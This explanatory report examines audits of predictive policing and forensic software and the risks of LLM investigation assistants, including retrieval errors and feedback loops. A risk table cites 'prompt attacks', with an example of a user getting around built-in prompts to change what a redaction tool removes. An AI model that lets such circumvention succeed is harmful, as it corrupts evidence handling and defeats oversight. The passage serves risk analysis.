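# What audits of predictive policing and forensic software show about AI assistants in criminal investigation

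## Police prediction and forensic software, and who has audited it

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or which people will be involved in it. Forensic software produces output used as evidence, or as a lead, about who did something. The two overlap. In 2013 the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published what became the field's standard guide. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the guide sorted prediction into four kinds, one of which was identifying who had committed a crime already recorded.

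American police forces have bought a good deal of predictive and forensic software since about 2010. Los Angeles and Chicago shut down their best-known programmes for scoring people, in each case after an inspector general's review, but law enforcement agencies still use prediction. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol system that scans licence-plate records and flags vehicles for stops because of their driving patterns. The Justice Department's list of its own AI uses, which includes crime prediction, grew by 31 percent in a year, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, reports that departments are also adopting AI assistants, which are tools built on large language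 models that search, transcribe, summarise or draft from case material. Only the older software has a long audit record, and that record is the best available guide to what might go wrong with the assistants.

### Four families of tool

A place-based forecast is a prediction that a type of crime will occur in a small area during a set period. Such forecasts grew out of hot-spot policing, which means sending patrols to the few places where crime clusters. About nine in ten US agencies did this in some form by 2008, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), and federal money then funded efforts to turn maps of past crime into forecasts. PredPol, the best-known product (its maker was later renamed Geolitica), started in one area of Los Angeles in 2011. Its mathematics came from seismology, since one burglary raises the short-term risk of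 another nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The software used ten years of records on the type, place and time of crimes, but no data about individuals, to draw red boxes on a map for each twelve-hour period. Officers were supposed to go to the boxes between radio calls and be seen, but they mostly drove through. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) counted 24,247 visits in January 2019, about 74 percent of which lasted less than a minute.

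A risk list scores and ranks people by how likely they are to be involved in future crime, in some versions as victims as well as offenders. The idea has a reasonable basis, since a small share of people accounts for a large share of violence. Los Angeles began its list in 2011 under a programme called Operation LASER, Chicago's Strategic Subject List followed in 2012, and Pasco County in Florida kept a list of "prolific offenders". In Los Angeles, analysts added up points for things like gang membership, gun arrests and contacts with police, without machine learning, and the twelve highest scorers in each area went on the list. Follow-up varied by station. Some sent letters, one told patrol officers to try to contact people daily, and two of the eight areas that inspectors visited did no follow-up.

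Gunshot detectors and face recognition both turn a signal (a bang, a face on a camera) into something an officer can act on. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones. New York began using it in 2014 over about 15 square miles and now has more than 2,000 sensors covering some 90 square miles. When the sensors pick up possible gunfire, a company employee reviews the recording, ideally in under a minute. If it seems to be a gunshot, officers get a phone alert and go to the spot. Face recognition software compares a "probe" photograph with a database and returns a list of candidates, ranked by similarity, from which an analyst may pick a lead. Federal agencies were using it by 2020, along with software for matching fingerprints. In *Forensic Technology*, testimony to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, Howard (2024) pointed out that the program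 can return a list however bad the photograph is, and that the person police want may not be in the database.

DNA interpretation software, or probabilistic genotyping, analyzes samples that older methods can't handle, such as mixtures from several people, tiny traces and degraded material. It produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. By 2016 the software was used widely enough that the president's council of science advisers examined it, and they found too few studies to validate it fully on complex mixtures. One official told the GAO that investigators generally skip to the conclusion about whether the person is included or excluded. The ratio measures how much the evidence should change one's prior odds that the suspect contributed to the sample. It is not the chance that the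 suspect is guilty, as some read it, or the chance that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, as Howard roughly describes it.

### From record to court

All of these tools are used in the same sequence. The tool takes in records and produces an output, an officer acts on that output, and the action creates a new record. Some of those new records reach a court.

According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone arrested in the previous four years got a risk score, whether or not they were convicted. From March 2015 police included the scores in the narrative section of arrest reports, so a score based on one arrest could appear in the report of a later one. The department also sometimes sent prosecutors records that included a defendant's score.

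A feedback loop occurs when a tool's output changes the data the tool later uses. Its strength depends on how crimes get into the data. Officers discover some crimes themselves, including most drug possession, while members of the public report others. Extra patrols increase the number of discovered crimes much more than the number of reported ones. Los Angeles used PredPol only for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles, which owners usually report, so the loop should have been weaker than in a forecast of drug crime. Some tools, such as DNA programs, have almost no feedback loop because their result in one case does not ordinarily affect their result in the next.

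Poor validation is an earlier problem, arising between the input and the output. Validation means testing a tool against known answers, under the conditions in which it will be used. Police forces tend to fall short on testing under those conditions. RAND evaluated the first version of Chicago's model, but by the time RAND published its evaluation, the police department was announcing that it had moved on to the fifth, and nobody evaluated versions two to five. DNA software has been studied, but developers and law enforcement agencies carried out most of the studies.

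Accountability is also weak once an officer acts. Somebody should then be able to reconstruct what the tool produced, what the officer did because of it, and who else received the result. Los Angeles inspectors could not clearly connect most of the stops and arrests in the LASER database with the programme, and many of the bulletins about listed people no longer existed because the department had no rule for keeping them. In Chicago, senior technical staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the sheriff, the mayor's office and the prosecutors had all received them in some form. A defence lawyer is poorly placed to ask for a score when police managers do not know it was shared.

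### Precision, recall and base rate

A tool's accuracy includes both its precision, the share of its alerts or hits that are correct, and its recall, the share of the relevant items that it finds. Neither makes much sense without the base rate, which is how common those items were to begin with.

In an invented city, microphones pick up 1,000 loud bangs in a month, and 50 of them are gunshots, a base rate of 5 percent. The software flags 45 of the 50 gunshots, so its recall is 90 percent. It also flags one in ten of the other 950 bangs, which makes 95 false alarms. Police therefore receive 140 alerts, of which 45 are real, so precision is 32 percent. If gunfire drops to 10 bangs in 1,000 and the software doesn't change, it still flags nine in ten gunshots, but police get 9 real alerts and 99 false ones, and precision falls to about 8 percent.

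Precision depends partly on how common the predicted event is, so a precision figure from a violent district is a poor guide to the same software's precision in a quiet one. For the same reason, most people on a long list of those "at risk" of something as rare as a shooting will never be involved in one, even if the scoring is quite good.

### Who looks, and what they can get at

Inspectors general, officials who investigate an agency from outside its chain of command, usually get the most access to a police department's own systems. The Los Angeles inspectors had the databases and dashboards and interviewed staff in eight areas, but they still could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime. Two systems that logged the time officers spent in PredPol's boxes gave very different totals, with 3,877 hours against 901 in one area and 9 against 373 in another. One box with 458 logged visits in a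 month contained a police facility. The review might not have happened without outside pressure. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* traces it to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group that published a critical report in May 2018 and asked for a review. Police leaders announced changes to the programme seven months after the inspectors reported, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

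City auditors review spending, so they see contracts, invoices and whatever the police track about a vendor's performance, but they may not see the product. New York police told the city's auditors that ShotSpotter does not disclose the exact location of its sensors even to the police. At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face and fingerprint software that vendors submit. However, the fingerprint vendors submit theirs without product names or version numbers, so a police laboratory cannot look up the results for the software it owns.

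Academics often have only published crime data, and build simulations from it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) does this for Baltimore, where police had been using such tools since about 2018 with no prior study of how they might behave there over time. A simulation can run the feedback loop for 300 days without harming anyone, but it has to assume how police patrol. Journalists work from documents and the accounts of people affected by the tools. Associated Press reporters revealed the Border Patrol programme, and The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, checked a forecasting tool's output and found a low success rate.

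Courts and defence experts examine a tool as part of a single case. A judge can order a company to hand over material that reporters and professors would not get, including source code. But the order covers only that case, and the defence has to know that a tool was used.

Auditors differ in their access and often in the questions they are answering. An audit of accuracy compares a tool's output with what happened. An audit of compliance compares conduct with a law, policy or contract. An evaluation of effects compares what happened with what would have happened without the tool, which requires a control group or a decent substitute.

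The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, from June 2024, has mixed findings on ShotSpotter. The system did well on compliance, meeting its contract's 90 percent target in 2022 everywhere except Manhattan. The formula divides the number of alerts sent to police by the sum of those alerts and the shootings missed. This resembles recall, but the numerator includes false alarms, so each additional one raises the score.

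The results on accuracy were much worse, or at least much less clear. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, or 13 percent. They found 47 to be unfounded and could not settle the other 771, so the share of alerts that were real shootings that month was somewhere between 13 and 95 percent. The police objected, fairly, that later evidence may confirm some of the unsettled alerts, but they do not collect the data that would show how many. ShotSpotter also maintains that the auditors used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported.

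Officers reached ShotSpotter alerts an average of 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than they reached emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. This comparison does not show whether the faster response saved anyone. The New York City Comptroller later refused to register an extension of the contract, according to *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

Compliance audits can be valuable where accuracy is not the issue. According to *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (2026), an independent audit in November 2026 recommended that Seattle police get a warrant before using their Real Time Crime Center to track people, a safeguard that would be just as necessary with better cameras.

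The effects of predictive policing are its least studied aspect and the hardest to establish. In Los Angeles, recorded patrol time in PredPol boxes rose 41 percent from 2017 to 2018 while vehicle crime fell 3 percent, and the inspectors rightly declined to conclude much from this. A review presented at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) covered 161 studies of place-based prediction. Six were field experiments, which found effects ranging from none to moderate. The other 155 looked back at existing data, mainly to see whether the predictions were accurate.

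Accuracy is a poor measure of whether forecasts help prevent crime, because if police send a patrol car to the predicted area and it deters a burglar, the forecast is counted as wrong. The effect also depends on how police respond. In one of the six experiments, in Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned districts different ways of acting on predictions. Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the work, told the workshop that property crime fell 31 percent where a marked police car went to the predicted area. Property crime did not fall in the same way where officers were only told about the predictions, and violent crime did not change under any of the responses.

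## How an AI assistant works through a case file

Police are buying AI assistants because they already hold more evidence than they can go through, whereas they bought forecasts and risk scores to find out where to look. Detectives in Anchorage, Alaska, sometimes have over 1,000 hours of jail calls to search for a name or a threat, the city's police chief said in KTOO's *Anchorage police adopt AI to analyze investigative data*. That is about six months of full-time listening. Cellebrite (2026), a company that sells software for extracting phone data, says forensic examiners report phones holding close to a terabyte.

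An assistant converts this material into text, finds passages that seem relevant to a detective's question, and uses a language model to write an answer from them. Each step can lose or change information. The later steps mostly work from the text rather than the original recording or photograph, so an early mistake carries through.

### What police use in 2026

Longeye, a San Francisco startup, launched its assistant in October 2025. A detective uploads the phone data, jail calls, video and documents from one case, and can then search them, ask questions about them or have the software draft a warrant or a case summary. Longeye (2026) reports that 35 US agencies used it in the first three months of 2026, up from 16 in 2025. Police in Redmond, Washington, helped develop it, and detectives in Oklahoma City use it on jail calls and financial records. A department of 20 officers would pay about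 $5,000 a year, according to Government Technology's *Can a New AI-Powered Platform Help Police Close Cases?*

Closure, a rival product, works in much the same way. After Anchorage police tested it for four months, the city's assembly unanimously approved a five-year contract for $375,000. Closure was the first AI software the department had adopted, though it had tried and rejected a report-writing program. Cellebrite's assistant, Genesis, went on general sale in June 2026. By then more than 800 people in 300 agencies had tried it on live cases, according to Forensic Focus' *Cellebrite Launches The New Age Of Investigations With Genesis, Now Generally Available* (2026).

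No single AI investigation tool dominates in Britain. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) describes forces adopting such tools "at a rapid pace", with different forces choosing or building different ones. Officers also use general chatbots such as Microsoft's Copilot, which produced a false item in West Midlands Police's intelligence about a football match. Tools under development with Palantir, an American data analysis company, will let investigators use AI on data extracted from phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). A new £115 million national centre is supposed to speed up adoption across all 43 forces in England and Wales. The police chiefs' council (NPCC) expects AI to do more than six million hours of work a year, according to its announcement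 *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026).

Most of the evidence that assistants help comes from vendors and their customers. An Oklahoma City detective told reporters that monitoring murder suspects' jail calls used to take about 20 hours a week and now takes less than five, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*. In Redmond, Longeye says its software found a confession-like conversation in jail recordings that led officers to a spent shell casing. Redmond's police chief, who praises the product in the company's press releases, also runs a public safety technology consultancy, GeekWire noted. A Louisiana sheriff's lieutenant says Genesis found 16 unidentified victims on three suspects' devices in 15 minutes, work he estimated would have taken his investigators two weeks.

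These accounts are believable as reports of speed, but none includes a figure for what the software missed. Longeye's claim to have processed "34 years of detective work" in three months is weaker still, because the company converts files into hours at fixed rates, such as 100 pages an hour. The total is roughly how long someone would take to go through everything, which no department would have paid anyone to do. British forces' internal evaluations also mostly suggest productivity gains, but the College of Policing wants more robust studies before it relies on those findings.

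Even so, there is a good case for adoption, because often nobody would otherwise review the material. Anchorage's police chief told Axios, in *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases*, that his department screens out some cases because it lacks the capacity to handle them. He said the software is helping it restart investigations into missing Alaska Natives, because a new detective can get up to speed on an old file in hours instead of weeks. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about searching video for a "person on a bicycle". The software may miss some relevant frames, but any it finds are a gain if a manual search would take weeks and nobody was going to do one.

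That argument is weaker where the assistant replaces work that people were doing, as with the 15 hours a week of jail calls in Oklahoma City. There, the assistant's output should be compared with what a detective would have heard. Amy Kimpel, who directs an innocence clinic at California Western School of Law, is worried about privacy. She told reporters that the impracticality of going through everyone's data was the last privacy protection people had, and that these tools remove it.

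### From phones and recordings to text

An assistant can search only the material it has been given. *How We Deployed AI Agents* (Vrancken, 2026) describes in unusual detail how one was built for journalists, not police, to search the files on the 1986 murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. The archive fills about 250 metres of shelves. Only about a tenth of it is digitised, as some 3,700 scanned PDFs, which engineers converted to text with character-recognition software. If the assistant finds no mention of a suspect, the other nine tenths of the archive could still contain many.

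Phone data comes as databases of messages, calls, contacts and locations. The phone-forensics system in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) exports these databases as rows, and a language model picks out names, phone numbers, email addresses and times from each row. An identifier links every item to its source, so an examiner can check whether the model has altered a number or attached it to the wrong person.

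It isn't always clear why a language model should handle such data. Calder and colleagues suggest that developers and users ask why they can't simply see the relevant information in raw form. In one of Longeye's showcase cases, police had about 300,000 phone records from the areas of two robberies and wanted to know which phones had been at both. Seven phones had. Four belonged to telemarketers, and the other three had communicated only with one another. An ordinary database query can find the numbers common to two lists without error, and the assistant adds the ability to ask for them in plain English.

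Speech is harder because transcription software has to work out both the words and who spoke them. Swapping two speakers on a jail call could attribute one man's confession to another. Local dialect and slang may cause the software to get the names of people or drugs wrong or miss them entirely. Some systems use a language model to tidy the transcript, which can add errors if developers haven't trained the model for that task. A model's safeguards may also remove swearing, even though the exact words matter in some cases, such as a charge of resisting a police officer. Longeye tries several transcription models on each audio file, which should help, although they may well get the same mumbled sentence wrong.

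Translation has both the greatest benefit and the greatest risk. In Oklahoma City, a sex crimes investigator had Longeye translate ten of a suspect's calls and found a confession, which turned a child rape case headed for trial into a likely plea agreement. Longeye advertises support for more than 100 languages so that English-speaking investigators can work without a native speaker. But an investigator who doesn't speak the language can't check the translation by playing the call, so someone who does needs to listen before anyone relies on the wording, even though the feature is supposed to save that person's time.

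One way to process video is to have a model write captions for the frames and then rank the frames by importance. Later searches may depend on those captions, so if a caption mentions a man at a door but leaves out his red jacket, a search for red jackets may not find him. Longeye also groups the faces in a case so that a detective can pull up every photograph of one person, which makes a form of face matching part of the assistant.

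### From a question to an answer

A large case file is too long for a language model to process at once, so the software splits the text into short passages. A cut can separate a sentence from the context that explains it. In an invented burglary case, a caller says that Dean took the van on Friday, and a minute later adds, "He's going to burn it." If the software cuts the transcript between those sentences, the second passage won't include the words "Dean" or "van", so a search for what happened to the van may find only the first. Vrancken's team gave their system a way to fetch whole documents because search alone returned fragments out of order.

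The next step, retrieval, selects the passages most relevant to a question. Keyword search looks for exact terms and works well for names and number plates if the transcript spells them correctly. Semantic search looks for similar meaning. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, and the software ranks passages by how close their lists are to the question's. A common measure of closeness treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The Palme system combines both kinds of search.

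The passages closest in meaning to a search aren't always the most important to a case. "I never had a gun" and "I had a gun" may both rank highly because they are about the same thing, while a passage that uses a private nickname for the gun may not. The software also usually passes only the top few passages to the model. If 40 passages in a file matter and the software passes on ten, recall can't exceed 25 percent.

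The model then receives the question and the passages and generates an answer from them. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. It reduces hallucination, which is content that the source material does not support, because the model has the relevant facts in its input and depends less on patterns from its training. But if the search misses the key passage, the model may make up something plausible. Even if the search succeeds, the model can still treat two men called Dean as one person or report a witness's guess as fact.

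Longeye's makers stress that the tool is a "closed sandbox", walled off from outside information. The sandbox is useful because it keeps web pages and other people's cases out of the file, but it doesn't remove what the language model learned from the enormous amount of other text it was trained on. Calder and colleagues describe retrieval as giving the documents priority over the model's training, which is a weaker guarantee than using only the documents.

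Citations are the main safeguard. Both Longeye and Genesis link their findings to the source, so an officer can check a doubtful sentence in seconds. Longeye once flagged a phone call as a confession when a suspect's priest was reading aloud, in Spanish, a Bible passage about confessing sins. Investigators listened to 15 seconds of the call and dismissed the flag. Kimpel wondered how many would dismiss it if the mistake were less obvious.

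Citations also can't show what the assistant left out. If it reports that nobody on the calls mentions an alibi, there may be no citation to click on, and the only full check is to listen to the calls. Detectives may not ask about an alibi at all. Kimpel worries that they will write prompts looking for something incriminating and won't search for what might help the suspect. The retrieval step doesn't correct for this, because it returns passages that resemble the question.

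Small losses add up across the steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that transcription preserves 95 percent of the important remarks in a set of foreign-language calls, translation preserves 95 percent of what remains, retrieval 90 percent and the written answer 95 percent. If the losses are independent, about 77 percent of the remarks reach the detective, although no single step looks bad. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports a similar warning from a British mapping project that chained AI systems may inherit and compound earlier errors.

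### Assistants that plan their own searches

In the basic design, one question produces one search. Newer tools use agents, which are language models that can run searches and base further searches on the results. In the Palme project's more elaborate version, a coordinating model breaks a question into one to five lines of research, and another model runs three to five searches for each line. The coordinating model then checks whether the results are sufficient. If they are, it writes the report, and if not, it starts new lines of research.

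Using the results of one search to write the next can recover evidence that a single search would miss. In one example, a first search apparently turned up a reference to a 1986 interview, and the agent put "1986" into its next query. But if the first search returns the wrong Dean, the next five may collect a good deal of accurate, well-cited information about him. The system also determines when to stop, so it can write a polished report after a thin search. Vrancken's team built nearly everything after the scanning stage in four working days, and his account includes no measurements of how often the answers were right.

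Cellebrite says Genesis suggests next steps to investigators as well as answering their questions, and the company has added a setting that restricts searches to the terms of a warrant. Closure can offer detectives alternative theories and suspects once it has processed the evidence. Anchorage's police chief values this as a way to resolve open questions before trial. It might also counter the habit of looking only for evidence of guilt, if detectives take the alternatives seriously.

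### Fifteen tasks and seventeen risks

The fullest attempt to list what could go wrong is a study by Calder and colleagues, who work in computing and law at three British universities. They asked how a language model might cause a criminal case in England and Wales to wrongly proceed or stop. An invented detail in a witness statement could do either, by making a weak case look strong enough to charge or by giving the defence a way to discredit an honest witness.

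They first drew up 15 policing tasks from literature reviews and from research mapping the AI tools that British police already use. Eight are investigation tasks, such as transcribing an interview or listing the points that a witness statement fails to prove. Five are intelligence tasks, mostly summarising and searching. The other two are looking up police policy and drafting the case report that informs a charging decision. They left out general office work and chose tasks that police could plausibly hand to a language model within five years. Many were already being trialled, including drafting witness statements in Hertfordshire.

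They then worked out 17 risks, some from the known properties of language models and some from the needs of the courts, and wrote 42 examples of how these risks might affect a case. They sorted the risks by what an outsider can observe about a tool.

| Group | Risks | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (7) | Omissions and additions; inaccuracy; outdated information; altered style; misread dialect or idiom; social bias; unclear status of drafts | Two officers' statements come out almost identical, and the defence suggests collusion |
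| Inputs (3) | Poor prompts; prompt attacks; leaks to third parties | A user gets around the built-in prompts and changes what a redaction tool removes |
| Evaluation (2) | No agreed right answer; no agreed tests | People at a meeting dispute its summary, and there is no recording |
| Systems engineering (5) | Unreliable performance; unrecorded versions; loss of the supplier; chained tools; lack of expert witnesses | Nobody recorded the software's settings, so nobody can repeat the result |

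The study ran no tools and counted no errors, so it can't show how often any of this happens. Seven of the 17 risks concern outputs, but that reflects how finely the study divides them and doesn't show where most errors occur. According to the study, codes of practice should deal with most of the engineering problems, while omissions, inaccuracy and sensitivity to the wording of prompts are intrinsic to the technology and will become rarer without disappearing. The study also acknowledges that it is, in effect, a "crib sheet for defence lawyers".

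### How assistants differ from the older tools

Place-based forecasts and gunshot detectors each answer one question that their designers chose in advance. An AI assistant responds to whatever question a detective types, and two detectives may word the same question differently and get different answers. Even identical wording can produce different text on different days, because language models usually generate their output with some randomness.

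Auditors can also score the output of the older tools. They can check whether a car theft happened in the predicted box, and New York's auditors could at least sort gunshot alerts into confirmed, unfounded and unsettled. A case summary has no single right answer to compare it with. Every sentence can be accurate and the summary can still leave out the one fact that mattered, and two experienced detectives might disagree about which fact that was. Some of an assistant's other work does have right answers. Auditors can check a transcript against the recording, and people can listen to a set of calls to establish which ones contain threats.

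A risk score of 400 needs explaining before anyone can use it, whereas an AI assistant's fluent paragraph with citations looks like a colleague's work and can go straight into a file. In one scenario in PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a British policy brief, an officer takes over an investigation and uses a chatbot to learn the key details. Unlike the colleague handing over the case, that officer can't rely on memory of the file to notice anything the chatbot leaves out.

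Longeye doesn't predict who will commit crimes, and it keeps each case separate, so it is not a risk list. The distinction is less clear for a tool that proposes suspects. Chicago's list at least gave each person a number that an inspector could later compare with what that person did, while a paragraph explaining why someone deserves a second look gives an inspector much less to check.

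## How patrol forecasts learn from the patrols they cause

PredPol published its method, which few forecasting companies have done, so most research on feedback loops starts from its formula. Researchers have shown that a forecast can keep sending police back to the same streets because earlier patrols found crime there. Most of the evidence for these runaway loops comes from theory and simulation. The few studies of real patrols have found more mixed results, partly because patrols prevent some crimes as well as finding others.

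### The aftershock formula

PredPol divides a city into boxes, 500 feet on each side, and estimates a crime rate for each one. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t. The constant μ is the background rate, which reflects how much crime the box usually has. The sum runs over every earlier crime recorded in the box, and tᵢ is the time of each one. Each recorded crime adds an aftershock, an increase in the rate that starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.

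In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary raises the rate to 0.08. A week later about half of that increase remains, so the rate is about 0.065, and after a month it is almost back to 0.05.

Crime records don't show which burglaries are background crimes and which are aftershocks, so the software estimates this. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω and calculates how likely each crime is to be an aftershock of an earlier one. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Police get a map of the boxes with the highest estimated crime rates.

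The formula omits race and income, but it also omits patrols. Each tᵢ is a crime that police recorded. An unreported burglary adds nothing to the rate, while a crime that an officer found only because the software sent a car there counts as much as any other. Ensign and colleagues conclude that PredPol predicts where police will record incidents, which may not be where crime happens.

### Two areas and one officer

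Ensign and colleagues model a city with two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that the officer patrols A the next day.

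The model is generous to the police. The officer has no prejudices and finds crime in each area at exactly the true rate.

If A and B have equal crime rates, the officer should divide the days evenly, but nothing in the urn pushes the split towards half and half. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so A could end up with 10 percent of patrols or 90 percent. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 300 red balls and 100 black ones, A will very probably keep between 70 and 80 percent of the patrols. In this case the loop roughly preserves the old imbalance instead of correcting it, because the extra patrols in A find enough crime to keep A's share high.

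Small differences in crime rates have a more dramatic effect. Suppose a visit to A has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11 percent chance. The chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. With equal numbers of balls, this comes to 10/21, or 47.6 percent. A's share of the urn then slips below half, so the officer visits A less often and finds even less crime there. Whatever A's current share, its share of new balls is lower. In the long run, B gets every patrol, although it has only a tenth more crime.

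The long-run result can take a very long time to arrive, though. In this model, A's pile of balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of B's. Starting from an even split, B's pile has to grow about 2,000-fold before A's share of patrols drops to a third, and a real city would have changed a great deal by then. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more. It also runs faster when old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol, because each new crime is then a larger share of the remaining data.

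Ensign and colleagues simulated this faster version using drug-crime figures from Oakland, California. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of vanishing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the busier of two areas moved towards 100 percent.

### Adding reports from the public

Most forecasts also use reported incidents, and the same two areas of Oakland show how much difference this makes. The areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7 percent of them to the area with more incidents (3.69/(3.69 + 2.82)).

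Give discovered and reported incidents equal weight, and call the busier area's share of patrols x. On an average day, the busier area adds 0.5 × 3.69 × x to the data from discovered incidents and 0.5 × 3.69 from reported ones, which comes to 1.845(1 + x). The quieter area gets the remaining patrols, 1 − x, so it adds 1.41(2 − x). The split settles when the busier area's share of the new data equals its share of patrols:

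x = 1.845(1 + x) / [1.845(1 + x) + 1.41(2 − x)]

Multiplying out gives 0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.599, so the busier area's share of patrols settles at 59.9 percent, about three percentage points too high.

Reported incidents shrink the error because residents of the quieter area keep calling the police on days when nobody patrols it. Their calls keep the area in the data and eventually make the starting records irrelevant. Solving the same equation with other weights shows how much the error depends on the mix.

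| Weight on discovered incidents | Busier area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

As Ensign and colleagues stress, reported incidents can't remove the error entirely, but an error of three points would be hard to notice in a real patrol schedule. The loop becomes serious when discovered incidents dominate the data.

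### Correcting the loop by discarding records

The proposed correction discards some discovered incidents, and a larger share of them where police patrol more. If A gets 90 percent of the patrols, the software discards 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, officers find nine times as many crimes in A, but the software keeps only 10 percent of them, compared with 90 percent of those from B, so the two areas contribute equally. If the crime rates differ, the contributions differ in the same ratio, and the urn settles on the correct split.

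Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Reported incidents can be kept, although the correction gives full weight to reports from whichever area the officer did not visit.

A police department could filter its data this way without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm, running each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts fluctuated widely and did not settle on the correct rates. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but hovered around those rates.

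The filter would be harder to use in a real department. It needs a record of which incidents officers discovered themselves and how often they patrolled each area, and Los Angeles had no reliable record of patrol time. (Text written by AI assistants raises a similar problem if nobody marks it before it goes back into police files.) The filter also assumes that discovered and reported incidents both follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work otherwise.

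### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland figures come from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), the study that made feedback loops a public issue. They wanted to compare police records with actual crime, which is normally impossible because nobody has a full list of crimes. Drug use is an exception because public health surveys ask about it. Lum and Isaac estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national drug survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched Oakland's demographics.

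Drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

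This result shows the algorithm reproducing an imbalance already in the records. It doesn't involve a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols found no additional crime. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the test shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries but not how many discoveries real patrols make.

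PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime or use arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data included drug incidents that led to no arrest. That answers only part of the objection, because drug possession is still mostly a crime that police discover themselves. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), also cites an email in which PredPol's lobbyist included drug crime among the crimes the company predicted.

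Other critics said that people don't always use drugs where they live. HRDAG answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Drug use away from home probably explains some of the difference between the maps, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole 200-fold gap. A more important limitation is that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had given to police, as The Markup (2021) pointed out.

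### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

PredPol's defence assumes that reported incidents are a reasonable guide to crime. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested what happens when reports are a poor guide. They chose Bogotá because few cities have such detailed figures on victimisation and reporting. Its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 districts, asking whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police.

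Akpinar and colleagues simulated crimes with an aftershock model and removed some so that each district matched its surveyed level of victimisation. They then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported and trained forecasts on the rest. The simulation included no arrests or patrols, so it couldn't produce a feedback loop. Even so, forecasts from both the aftershock model and a simple moving average moved hotspots away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts where people reported more.

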